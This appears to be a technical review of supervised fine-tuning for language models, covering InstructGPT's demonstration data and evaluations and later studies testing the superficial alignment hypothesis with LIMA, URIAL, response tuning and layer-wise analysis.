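Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 80 texts and compared them with the original models and with control models fine-tuned on texts of similar length and style. For each model size, human raters judged 120 responses to 40 prompts on the same kinds of subject as the 80 texts. Responses from the models trained on those texts came closest to the behavior the researchers wanted, and the effect grew with model size. The control models make it unlikely that the question-and-answer layout alone caused the change. But the researchers revised the texts based on their evaluations, and the test covered only the subjects the texts were meant to address.

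The models that customers could use through the API were trained differently from the final model in the InstructGPT paper. In its announcement, OpenAI described reinforcement learning as its core technique, but added in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later explained the difference in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in part. The method, called FeedME ("feedback made easy"), was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

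The table combines this information with the descriptions in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023).

| API model | Relation to other models | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Based on GPT-3 | Supervised, on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | Based on GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model outputs |
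| text-davinci-002 | Based on code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | Improved version of text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

Many people outside OpenAI assumed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with reinforcement learning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post that made this mistake about text-davinci-002. Its author had discussed the model's odd behavior with dozens of people over several months, none of whom pointed out the error. Both models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on data that included a selection of model-written responses, so older experiments on them are evidence about that method.

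Reinforcement learning may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, Jan Leike said that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on some of them, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed some of its effects to text-davinci-002. Outside researchers can no longer test text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003 through the API, because OpenAI shut them down on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations*.

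## How much of InstructGPT's improvement came from the supervised step?

The results that made InstructGPT well known all come from models trained with reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On closed-domain tasks, where a response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

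Ouyang and colleagues also tested the supervised model by itself. How much of the improvement came from the supervised step depends heavily on the measure. Training on demonstrations accounted for a large part of the gain in labelers' preferences and all of the drop in made-up information, but it barely changed the share of answers that were both true and informative.

### How OpenAI compared the models

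The test set had about 3,200 prompts, all from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. For each prompt, labelers read responses from several models, rated each from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction. They then ranked the responses, with ties allowed. The main measure was the win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which OpenAI chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

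The researchers tested GPT-3 with the customer's prompt alone and with a few-shot prefix meant to get it to follow instructions. Two of them competed to find the best prefix by each spending an hour trying prompts on GPT-3. The winning prefix was the one that led to the highest score from the reward model.

OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers from the same two vendors. These held-out labelers had written no training data and had not taken the screening test, so their ratings show whether the models had only learned the first group's preferences.

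### The gain in preferences

Plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the supervised model, and the models with reinforcement learning ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues describe each step as a significant improvement, and the held-out labelers ranked the models similarly.

The published win rates allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, which is odds of 5.67 to 1, and beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time, or 2.76 to 1. If odds multiply along a chain of models, as they do in a common model of paired comparisons, then

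odds of the supervised model beating GPT-3 ≈ 5.67 ÷ 2.76 ≈ 2.05

This is a win rate of about 67%. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the supervised step would account for about 41% of the total improvement and reinforcement learning for the rest.

The true share is probably higher, because the same calculation underestimates the supervised model wherever it can be checked against a measurement. It predicts that the supervised model would beat a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data 56% of the time, but the measured rate was about 70%. It also predicts that the supervised model would narrowly lose to GPT-3 with the prefix, which InstructGPT beat 71% of the time, but the supervised model ranked higher.

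The gap between the supervised model and InstructGPT reflects a difference in training prompts as well as in training method. Few of the demonstrations were for customers' prompts, while the later training steps used mostly customers' prompts and the test used only those. A supervised model trained on more demonstrations for customers' prompts might have come closer to InstructGPT.

### Made-up information

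OpenAI's January 2022 announcement gave separate figures for the supervised model on four measures. The first two rows combine results from models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
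| Toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The supervised model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning. The announcement gives a lower rate for InstructGPT than the 21% in the paper, but with either figure, supervised training on demonstrations accounts for the whole improvement over GPT-3.

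One likely reason is that the demonstrations were short and stayed close to the source text. For the zucchini recipe, the labeler's shopping list was nine ingredients separated by commas, without the quantities that InstructGPT invented. A longer, more detailed response can look more helpful to someone ranking outputs, but it also gives the model more chances to add something the source doesn't support.

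On appropriateness, the supervised model made about three quarters of the total gain.

### True answers and informative answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid saying anything false by declining to answer, so the test also measures how many answers are both true and informative. The table shows automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. In the first condition, the prompt contained six sample questions with answers. In the second, it also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

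| Prompt | Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Sample questions | True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Sample questions and instruction | True | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| Sample questions and instruction | True and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

When the prompt contained only sample questions, the supervised model gave true answers almost twice as often as GPT-3, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 2 percentage points. With the added instruction, nearly two thirds of its answers were true but uninformative. Supervised training on the demonstrations apparently made the model more likely to avoid false answers but not much more likely to give useful ones.

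InstructGPT's real lead is smaller than the table shows. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human raters found significant but small gains over GPT-3.

### Answering from a passage

Three of the other tests were on reading comprehension, with a passage and a question about it in the prompt. They use an F1 score, which measures how many words the response shares with a reference answer and falls if the response omits words or adds extra ones. For example, in one question from a test called DROP, the model must name the second-largest age group, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The response "25 to 44 years old" is equally correct but scores only 75 out of 100, because two of its five words aren't in the reference answer.

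The figures are again for the largest models. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning included updates on ordinary pretraining text, and the fifth column shows a version without them.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
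| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | No | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 7 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and 12 points below it on DROP. It also lost about 3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, and 2 points on translation from French. OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax" and discusses them mainly as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which this model had not undergone.

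The loss on DROP disappeared when the prompt contained examples, so the supervised model could still find the answers. It may have phrased them differently from the reference answers until the examples showed it the expected form. The supervised model scored highest of the four models on QuAC, where the questions about a passage form a conversation. Reinforcement learning without pretraining text did much more damage, and the resulting model scored 8 to 14 points below the supervised model on SQuAD v2 and QuAC and on DROP with examples.

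### Low toxicity from saying little

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings, some of them offensive, for a model to continue. Labelers rated responses to 1,729 of these for toxicity and for how plausibly they continued the text, which Ouyang and colleagues call continuity. The supervised model was the least toxic, but it also had the lowest continuity and ranked last overall, behind even GPT-3.

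Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the supervised model may have produced very short or degenerate text. This fits the short demonstrations it was trained on. A model that stops after a few words is unlikely to write either offensive text or a convincing continuation.

The automatic toxicity scores suggest another reason. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score rose from 0.234 to 0.400, while the supervised model's rose only from 0.211 to 0.256. The supervised model seems to have been worse at following this instruction. Its low scores may therefore be partly due to a lack of skill, and they aren't evidence that the demonstrations taught it to refuse.

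The supervised model also had stronger preferences on Winogender, which tests gender bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. A model with no preference between "he" and "she" scores 1 bit, and stronger preferences lower the score. GPT-3 scored 0.735, the supervised model 0.503 and InstructGPT 0.737. The 16 passes over the demonstrations may have made the supervised model overconfident in general, since Ouyang and colleagues found that models could become more certain whether or not their choices matched a stereotype.

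### The comparison with FLAN and T0

To test whether any large set of instructions could explain the supervised model's success, OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, the two collections of academic language tasks. It used the reward model to pick the best version of each, which in both cases was the one trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations.

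The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0 both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a prompt prefix. Ouyang and colleagues describe both as "slightly worse" than the supervised model, but the win rates suggest a wider gap. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against the supervised model and the T0 version won 26.8%, so labelers preferred the supervised model by more than two to one. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79% of the time.

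Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that academic datasets favor tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The other is that academic datasets lack variety, at least in the kinds of input real users care about.

The percentages used to support the task-type explanation are correct, but OpenAI's demonstrations did not closely match customers' requests either, because labelers had written most of the prompts. If the mix of tasks were the main problem, the FLAN and T0 models should have done about as well on classification and question answering and lost mostly on writing. Checking that would require win rates for each type of request, but the published ones combine all types.

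Some indirect evidence supports the explanation about variety. The FLAN model's reward score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind was unlikely to help. But the demonstrations may also have been less varied than you would expect from their number, because OpenAI made many of them from the same few-shot prompts.

The supervised model may also have learned what these particular judges liked. The people who wrote its demonstrations worked for the same researchers as the judges and followed similar guidance, while the answers in FLAN and T0 came from datasets that other researchers had built for other purposes. The comparison is good evidence that 13,000 suitable demonstrations can beat a million less suitable examples, but it does not show what made the demonstrations suitable.

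### How far the ratings generalize

OpenAI had selected its labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, so a high rating may mean only that a response suited this group. The held-out labelers gave similar rankings, which makes that less of a concern. OpenAI also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Still, the held-out labelers came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work. They also judged requests written by other people, so they could misread what a customer wanted, and most comparisons had only one labeler.

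The choice of prompts probably favored the supervised model over GPT-3. Most of the comparisons used prompts that customers had sent to earlier InstructGPT models, which had only supervised training. Those customers had presumably learned to write requests that such models handle well. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

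Almost all the prompts were in English. InstructGPT's handling of French and code is encouraging, but Ouyang and colleagues show it only through selected examples from the final model. They do not report measurements of how well the supervised model did in other languages.

### The supervised step in 2025 and 2026

Many developers still put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but on a much larger scale. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage procedure developed at Amazon for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available base model with 106 billion parameters. Its supervised stage used 9.01 million examples, about 700 times as many as InstructGPT's. The responses contained 27 billion tokens that counted toward the loss, more than 40,000 times the length of all of OpenAI's demonstrations, and the model was trained on them three times.

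Chang and colleagues argue that this stage builds abilities and is more than a warm-up. It teaches the model a consistent format that automatic checkers can read and gives it broad practice in conversation, mathematics, science, coding and tool use. Reinforcement learning can then improve these abilities rather than teach them from scratch.

The table covers the seven stages after supervised fine-tuning. Each row gives the model's scores immediately before and after one stage, on a test of what that stage was meant to improve.

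| Stage of reinforcement learning | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (difficult science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Instruction following | Multi-challenge (conversations with several turns) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General use of tools | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
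| Coding with tools | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Searching the web | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Human preferences (RLHF) | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Rufus-Air's supervised model scored 90.8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, above both the finished Rufus-Air (88.3) and GLM-4.5-Air (84.2), the original developer's fully trained version of the same base model. The largest gains after the supervised step were in following instructions over several turns and in creative writing. InstructGPT's results were similarly uneven, as reinforcement learning raised some scores a lot and lowered others.

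These scores can't show how much the supervised stage contributed, because Chang and colleagues compare its result with GLM-4.5-Air, not the base model. *EngGPT2* (2026) does include scores from before supervised fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 50.4 before it, 50.7 after it and 57.3 after a further stage called APO. On the 2026 AIME, the scores were 47, 53 and 70. The supervised stage helped more on MMLU-Redux, another knowledge test, where the score rose from 66.8 to 73.2, and then to 75.5 after APO. So on two of the three tests, most of the gain came after supervised fine-tuning.

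The two kinds of training have also become harder to separate. Many responses in Rufus-Air's supervised data came from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. A model that imitates such responses can pick up some of the effects of reinforcement learning without going through it. InstructGPT's supervised model had much less opportunity to do this because OpenAI's labelers wrote its demonstrations themselves.

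A high score after supervised fine-tuning does not reliably predict that a model will do well after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports many counterexamples from reasoning experiments that used more than a million GPU hours. Training on simpler or repeated examples could raise the supervised score without an equal benefit after reinforcement learning. Two better predictors were the loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI also used validation loss to choose the starting models for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, but not to choose the stand-alone supervised model.

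Developers also differ in what they do after the supervised step. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it is followed by reinforcement learning, training on preferences and training on a written charter. The paper reports that every stage raised the overall average, which rose from 52.2% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), three models had supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order. Two others had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, had no supervised stage.

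## Does fine-tuning teach answers or bring out what the model already has?

OpenAI's demonstrations for InstructGPT were far too short to contain the knowledge GPT-3 needed to answer customers' questions, yet training on them changed its responses a great deal. Either GPT-3 already had most of the ability and the demonstrations brought it out, or the training taught it new abilities.

### The two positions

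Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing ability. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which of the many formats in its pretraining data to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

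Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) therefore treats them as substantive training, not as a removable filter on a neutral core. This training can make a model lose some of its abilities or shift the values in its answers.

The point about the weights is correct, but a change to shared weights could still only select a format. One of Lin's own examples shows this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which has public weights, to refuse or give official answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Other groups removed the parameters most associated with this behavior and report that the model then answered the questions and kept most of its benchmark performance, so training had put some of the censorship in the weights without erasing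 the knowledge it suppressed.

The disagreement is about how much fine-tuning adds to the model, regardless of where in the network the changes occur. If fine-tuning only selects a format, some very simple change to a base model should produce nearly the same answers, and more training examples should soon stop helping.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a collection of academic language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

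Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 16 responses met the requirements.

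They also varied the training data for a smaller model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering poor responses out of the training data raised the average grade by half a point. More varied prompts also raised it, but adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

LIMA used only a thousand examples, but its responses were long. Multiplying their numbers by their average lengths gives about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than all of OpenAI's demonstrations. The result shows that a model needs few prompts to become a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because a small training set could also teach something new, and people rated whole responses rather than checking what the model knew.

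### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They first generated a response with the tuned model, taking its most likely token at each step. Then, at each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

The base model Llama-2-7B had the same top choice as its chat version at 77.7% of token positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The chat version's chosen token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. The chat version had gone through RLHF as well as supervised fine-tuning, but the result does not depend on RLHF. In two pairs where the tuned model had only supervised training, 93% to 95% of tokens were among the base model's top three.

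Most of the tokens that changed related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". In a response about dog breeds, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about its weight and length were already the base model's top choices. The two models' choices differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

Given that last finding, the 77.7% seems to show that the base model can supply the content of an answer once the tuned model has started it, not that it would have written 77.7% of the response on its own. The base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, and once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation.

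A change that affects few of a model's choices can still be complex. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which 5% to change, and how, could still be very complicated. In a 200-token response, the 22.3% of choices that differ come to about 45 tokens. One of them could be the digit that makes the answer to a sum correct, but it is counted the same as a word like "However".

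Lin and colleagues then changed only the prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples before every request, with the examples written in the style of a polite, well-organized assistant. With this prompt, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions in an automatic evaluation. URIAL is a form of few-shot prompting, but its examples show a general style instead of the task at hand. Getting assistant-like responses from these models therefore did not require changing their weights.

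### Training on responses without prompts

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model both what good responses look like and which response goes with which prompt. Hewitt and colleagues removed the pairing by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the LIMA responses without their prompts, a method they call response tuning. An automatic judge then compared the model's responses to real prompts with those of a normally tuned Llama-2-7B, and preferred them in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won only 2.4% against the normally tuned one. With OLMo-7B as the base model, the response-tuned version won 43.7% and the untuned version 4.7%.

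One possible explanation is that responses often repeat the request, so the training data still pairs requests with responses. A little under 10% of the LIMA responses began by repeating the request. When Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these openings, OLMo's win rate stayed about the same, at 43.3%.

They then tested whether the base model already knew which responses fit which prompts. They took random pairs of examples and checked how often a model gave a prompt's own response a higher probability than the response to the other prompt:

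p(own response | prompt) > p(other response | prompt)

A model that ignored the prompt would pass half the time. Fine-tuning did not improve the pass rate of either model tested. Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time untuned and 77.4% tuned, while OLMo-7B passed 74.5% untuned and 74.3% tuned.

A base model can rank responses well and still rarely write one. In the Peru example, the complete response "Lima" had a probability of 0.01 before training. Suppose that "Paris", which answers a different question, had a probability of 0.0001, and that most of the rest went to further questions. If training made every short, complete answer 70 times as likely, "Lima" would rise to 0.70 and "Paris" only to 0.007. The training data would not need to contain any information about Peru.

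However, the ranking test is easy. The response to a random other prompt is usually about a different subject, so a model can pass by matching topics. Preferring "Lima" to a recipe for tiramisu is much easier than preferring it to "Cusco". The test shows that pretraining had taught the models to match responses to prompts, but it doesn't show how often they knew the right answer.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran a similar experiment with four newer base models and the responses from three datasets. Human raters found most of the models' responses acceptable, with an average of 90% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 84% for the 2-billion-parameter version. The researchers also added refusals to the training responses, each explaining the rule behind it, but left out the harmful requests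 they answered. The models still refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with responses, so they must have recognized for themselves which requests the refusals were for.

Pairing instructions with responses did help somewhat. On prompts with several separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal fine-tuning and 69% after response tuning. Normally tuned models were also better at choosing a suitable layout, such as a numbered list for a brainstorming request.

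The same study contains evidence of damage. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on the Alpaca data.

| Test | Untuned | Trained on prompts and responses | Trained on responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 63.4 | 59.8 | 56.9 |
| OpenbookQA (science facts) | 33.6 | 37.4 | 32.2 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 60.0 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| ARC (science questions) | 66.3 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
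| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.7 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.1 | 75.4 | 74.9 |

The untuned model did best on five of the six tests, and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. An and colleagues reasonably conclude that the tuned models largely keep their abilities, but a change of format alone should not cause a loss of 4 to 8 points on most tests. Ten passes over 52,000 examples is a lot of training, so gentler settings might have avoided some of the loss.

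### Pretraining text that contains instructions

Developers increasingly include prompts paired with responses in pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that such data would make their results less surprising, because the "untuned" models would already have had some instruction tuning. They couldn't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, so they also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included such data in pretraining. The results were similar for both models.

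Even OLMo's pretraining data must have included many questions with answers from ordinary web pages. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how responses relate to instructions from sources such as Stack Exchange. This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which only claims that the ability comes from pretraining. But it means we can't tell from the experiments whether a model could learn to answer from text that contained no questions and answers.

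### Three rules in place of training

Response tuning still uses a thousand good responses. The hand-written rules described earlier use none. Hewitt and colleagues combined the rules with untuned Llama-2-7B by multiplying two sets of probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A token is unlikely to be chosen unless both factors give it a reasonable probability. The rules depend only on the length of the response and the tokens already in it, so everything that depends on the meaning of the prompt comes from the base model.

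| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the normally tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule that favors ending | 10.4% |
| Without the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the changes to 15 words | 16.3% |

Removing the rule that favors ending the response did the most harm, as one would expect from the arithmetic in the Peru example. The 15 words include "I", "We" and "Should", which the base model tended to use when it wrongly refused a request. They also include the angle bracket from the chat markers, which the model tended to repeat.

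The three rules together worked about as well as training on the best single narrow task the researchers tried. But a win rate of 24.4% is well short of the 50% that would mean equality, and the sample responses are mediocre. When asked how the US states got their names, the model wrote a coherent passage about the country's size and early settlers. Hewitt and colleagues print three responses and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, to be really good. The researchers also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, so a good deal of human judgment went into those 15 words.

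### What the judge rewards

Many of these results rest on a language model's preferences, which can be misleading, as Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) show in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from the task they were testing. One task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the other was answering factual questions that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o then compared the responses, using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper.

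| | LIMA examples | Examples from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics: preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time. That model answered like a chatbot, whereas the other wrote sub-questions, a separator and a final number. The judge preferred the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so win rates are not always misleading, but they can't be used to measure knowledge.

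This objection is weaker against the comparison between response tuning and normal tuning. Both models learned from the same responses, so they should write similarly, and the judge had less chance to reward one for its style. The objection matters more for the base model's 2.4%. A base model that gives the right answer and then rambles will lose nearly every comparison, so the jump from 2.4% to 43.3% may come largely from better style. That would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well, but the jump would then be little evidence that the answers became more correct.

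### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. Their tasks covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. With an invented b of 4, the factor would be about 1.8. No score can pass 100%, so the relation must break down somewhere, but there was no sign of the early plateau that the hypothesis seems to predict.

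The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. About 100 examples eliminated most of the avoidable formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept declining as the training set grew to its full size. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification that describes style well but reasoning poorly.

If accuracy rises with more training examples, the examples could be teaching the model to reason or making it use an existing ability more reliably. An and colleagues tested an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 55.7% of the GSM8K problems with eight worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3-8B reached only 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the models and test conditions differ, but it suggests that much of the ability was there before fine-tuning.

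Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote 100 questions about news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8 correctly. A version trained on multi-step questions answered 32 correctly, although its training data contained nothing about the events, so it must have made better use of what it knew or guessed better. The researchers report that this version was also better at learning and using new facts they gave it.

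*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the two kinds of learning by changing only a base model's last step, the linear map that turns the final internal state into token scores. It defines knowledge as superficial if the model can acquire it this way. Such changes were enough to make a model safe and non-toxic. They produced only part of the improvement from alignment on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, so the rest is not superficial by this definition.

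### How much information the adjustment contains

Much of the argument comes from the vagueness of the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable: the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

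C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, given a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program where they would otherwise need a long one.

The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of LoRA weights, so URIAL, LIMA and LoRA can be compared on one scale. The researchers use the model itself to compress prompts and examples, so text to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits. Text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the loss from earlier in different units. The complete response "Lima", which has probability 0.01, would take less than 7 bits.

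Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did hardly any better.

Half a kilobyte is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so this is the best evidence that the ability was already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains from more data. A short program may reach a high score but not the highest possible one, and the last few points can require a much longer program. They also object to defining superficial knowledge by the last linear step. Changing only that step gave long programs and poor scores, and they see no reason to count knowledge as new because it takes more steps to read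 out.

Some of the study's results fit the hypothesis less well. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the researchers could reach a GSM8K score of at most 58.4% from the pretrained version, using a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training made the ability much easier to reach, but apparently also raised the best achievable score. The result is harder to interpret because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The method also finds only upper bounds on the program length needed for a given score, so someone may yet find a shorter program or a better score for the pretrained model.

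Researchers also have not agreed on the length at which an adjustment stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose not to set a cutoff and instead report the whole trade-off between length and score.

### Changes inside the network

Two studies from 2026 examine how fine-tuning changes the network itself. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It measured how similarly the two versions arrange the same inputs at each layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, OLMo 2 32B, the match stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a separate training run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the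 early ones.

This seems to support the superficial view, because the model turns internal states into words mostly in its last layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers had almost no success reading the next token from layers before layer 50.

But the layers that change most were not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA to one part of the network at a time and tested the models on GSM8K. Training a single fifth of the layers, away from both ends, gave OLMo 2 7B an accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 28% for LoRA on all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. If learning to solve these problems were only a matter of output style, the last fifth should have done well. However, the best choice of layers varied between models, and choosing the best of several options by their scores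 on the same test overstates its accuracy.

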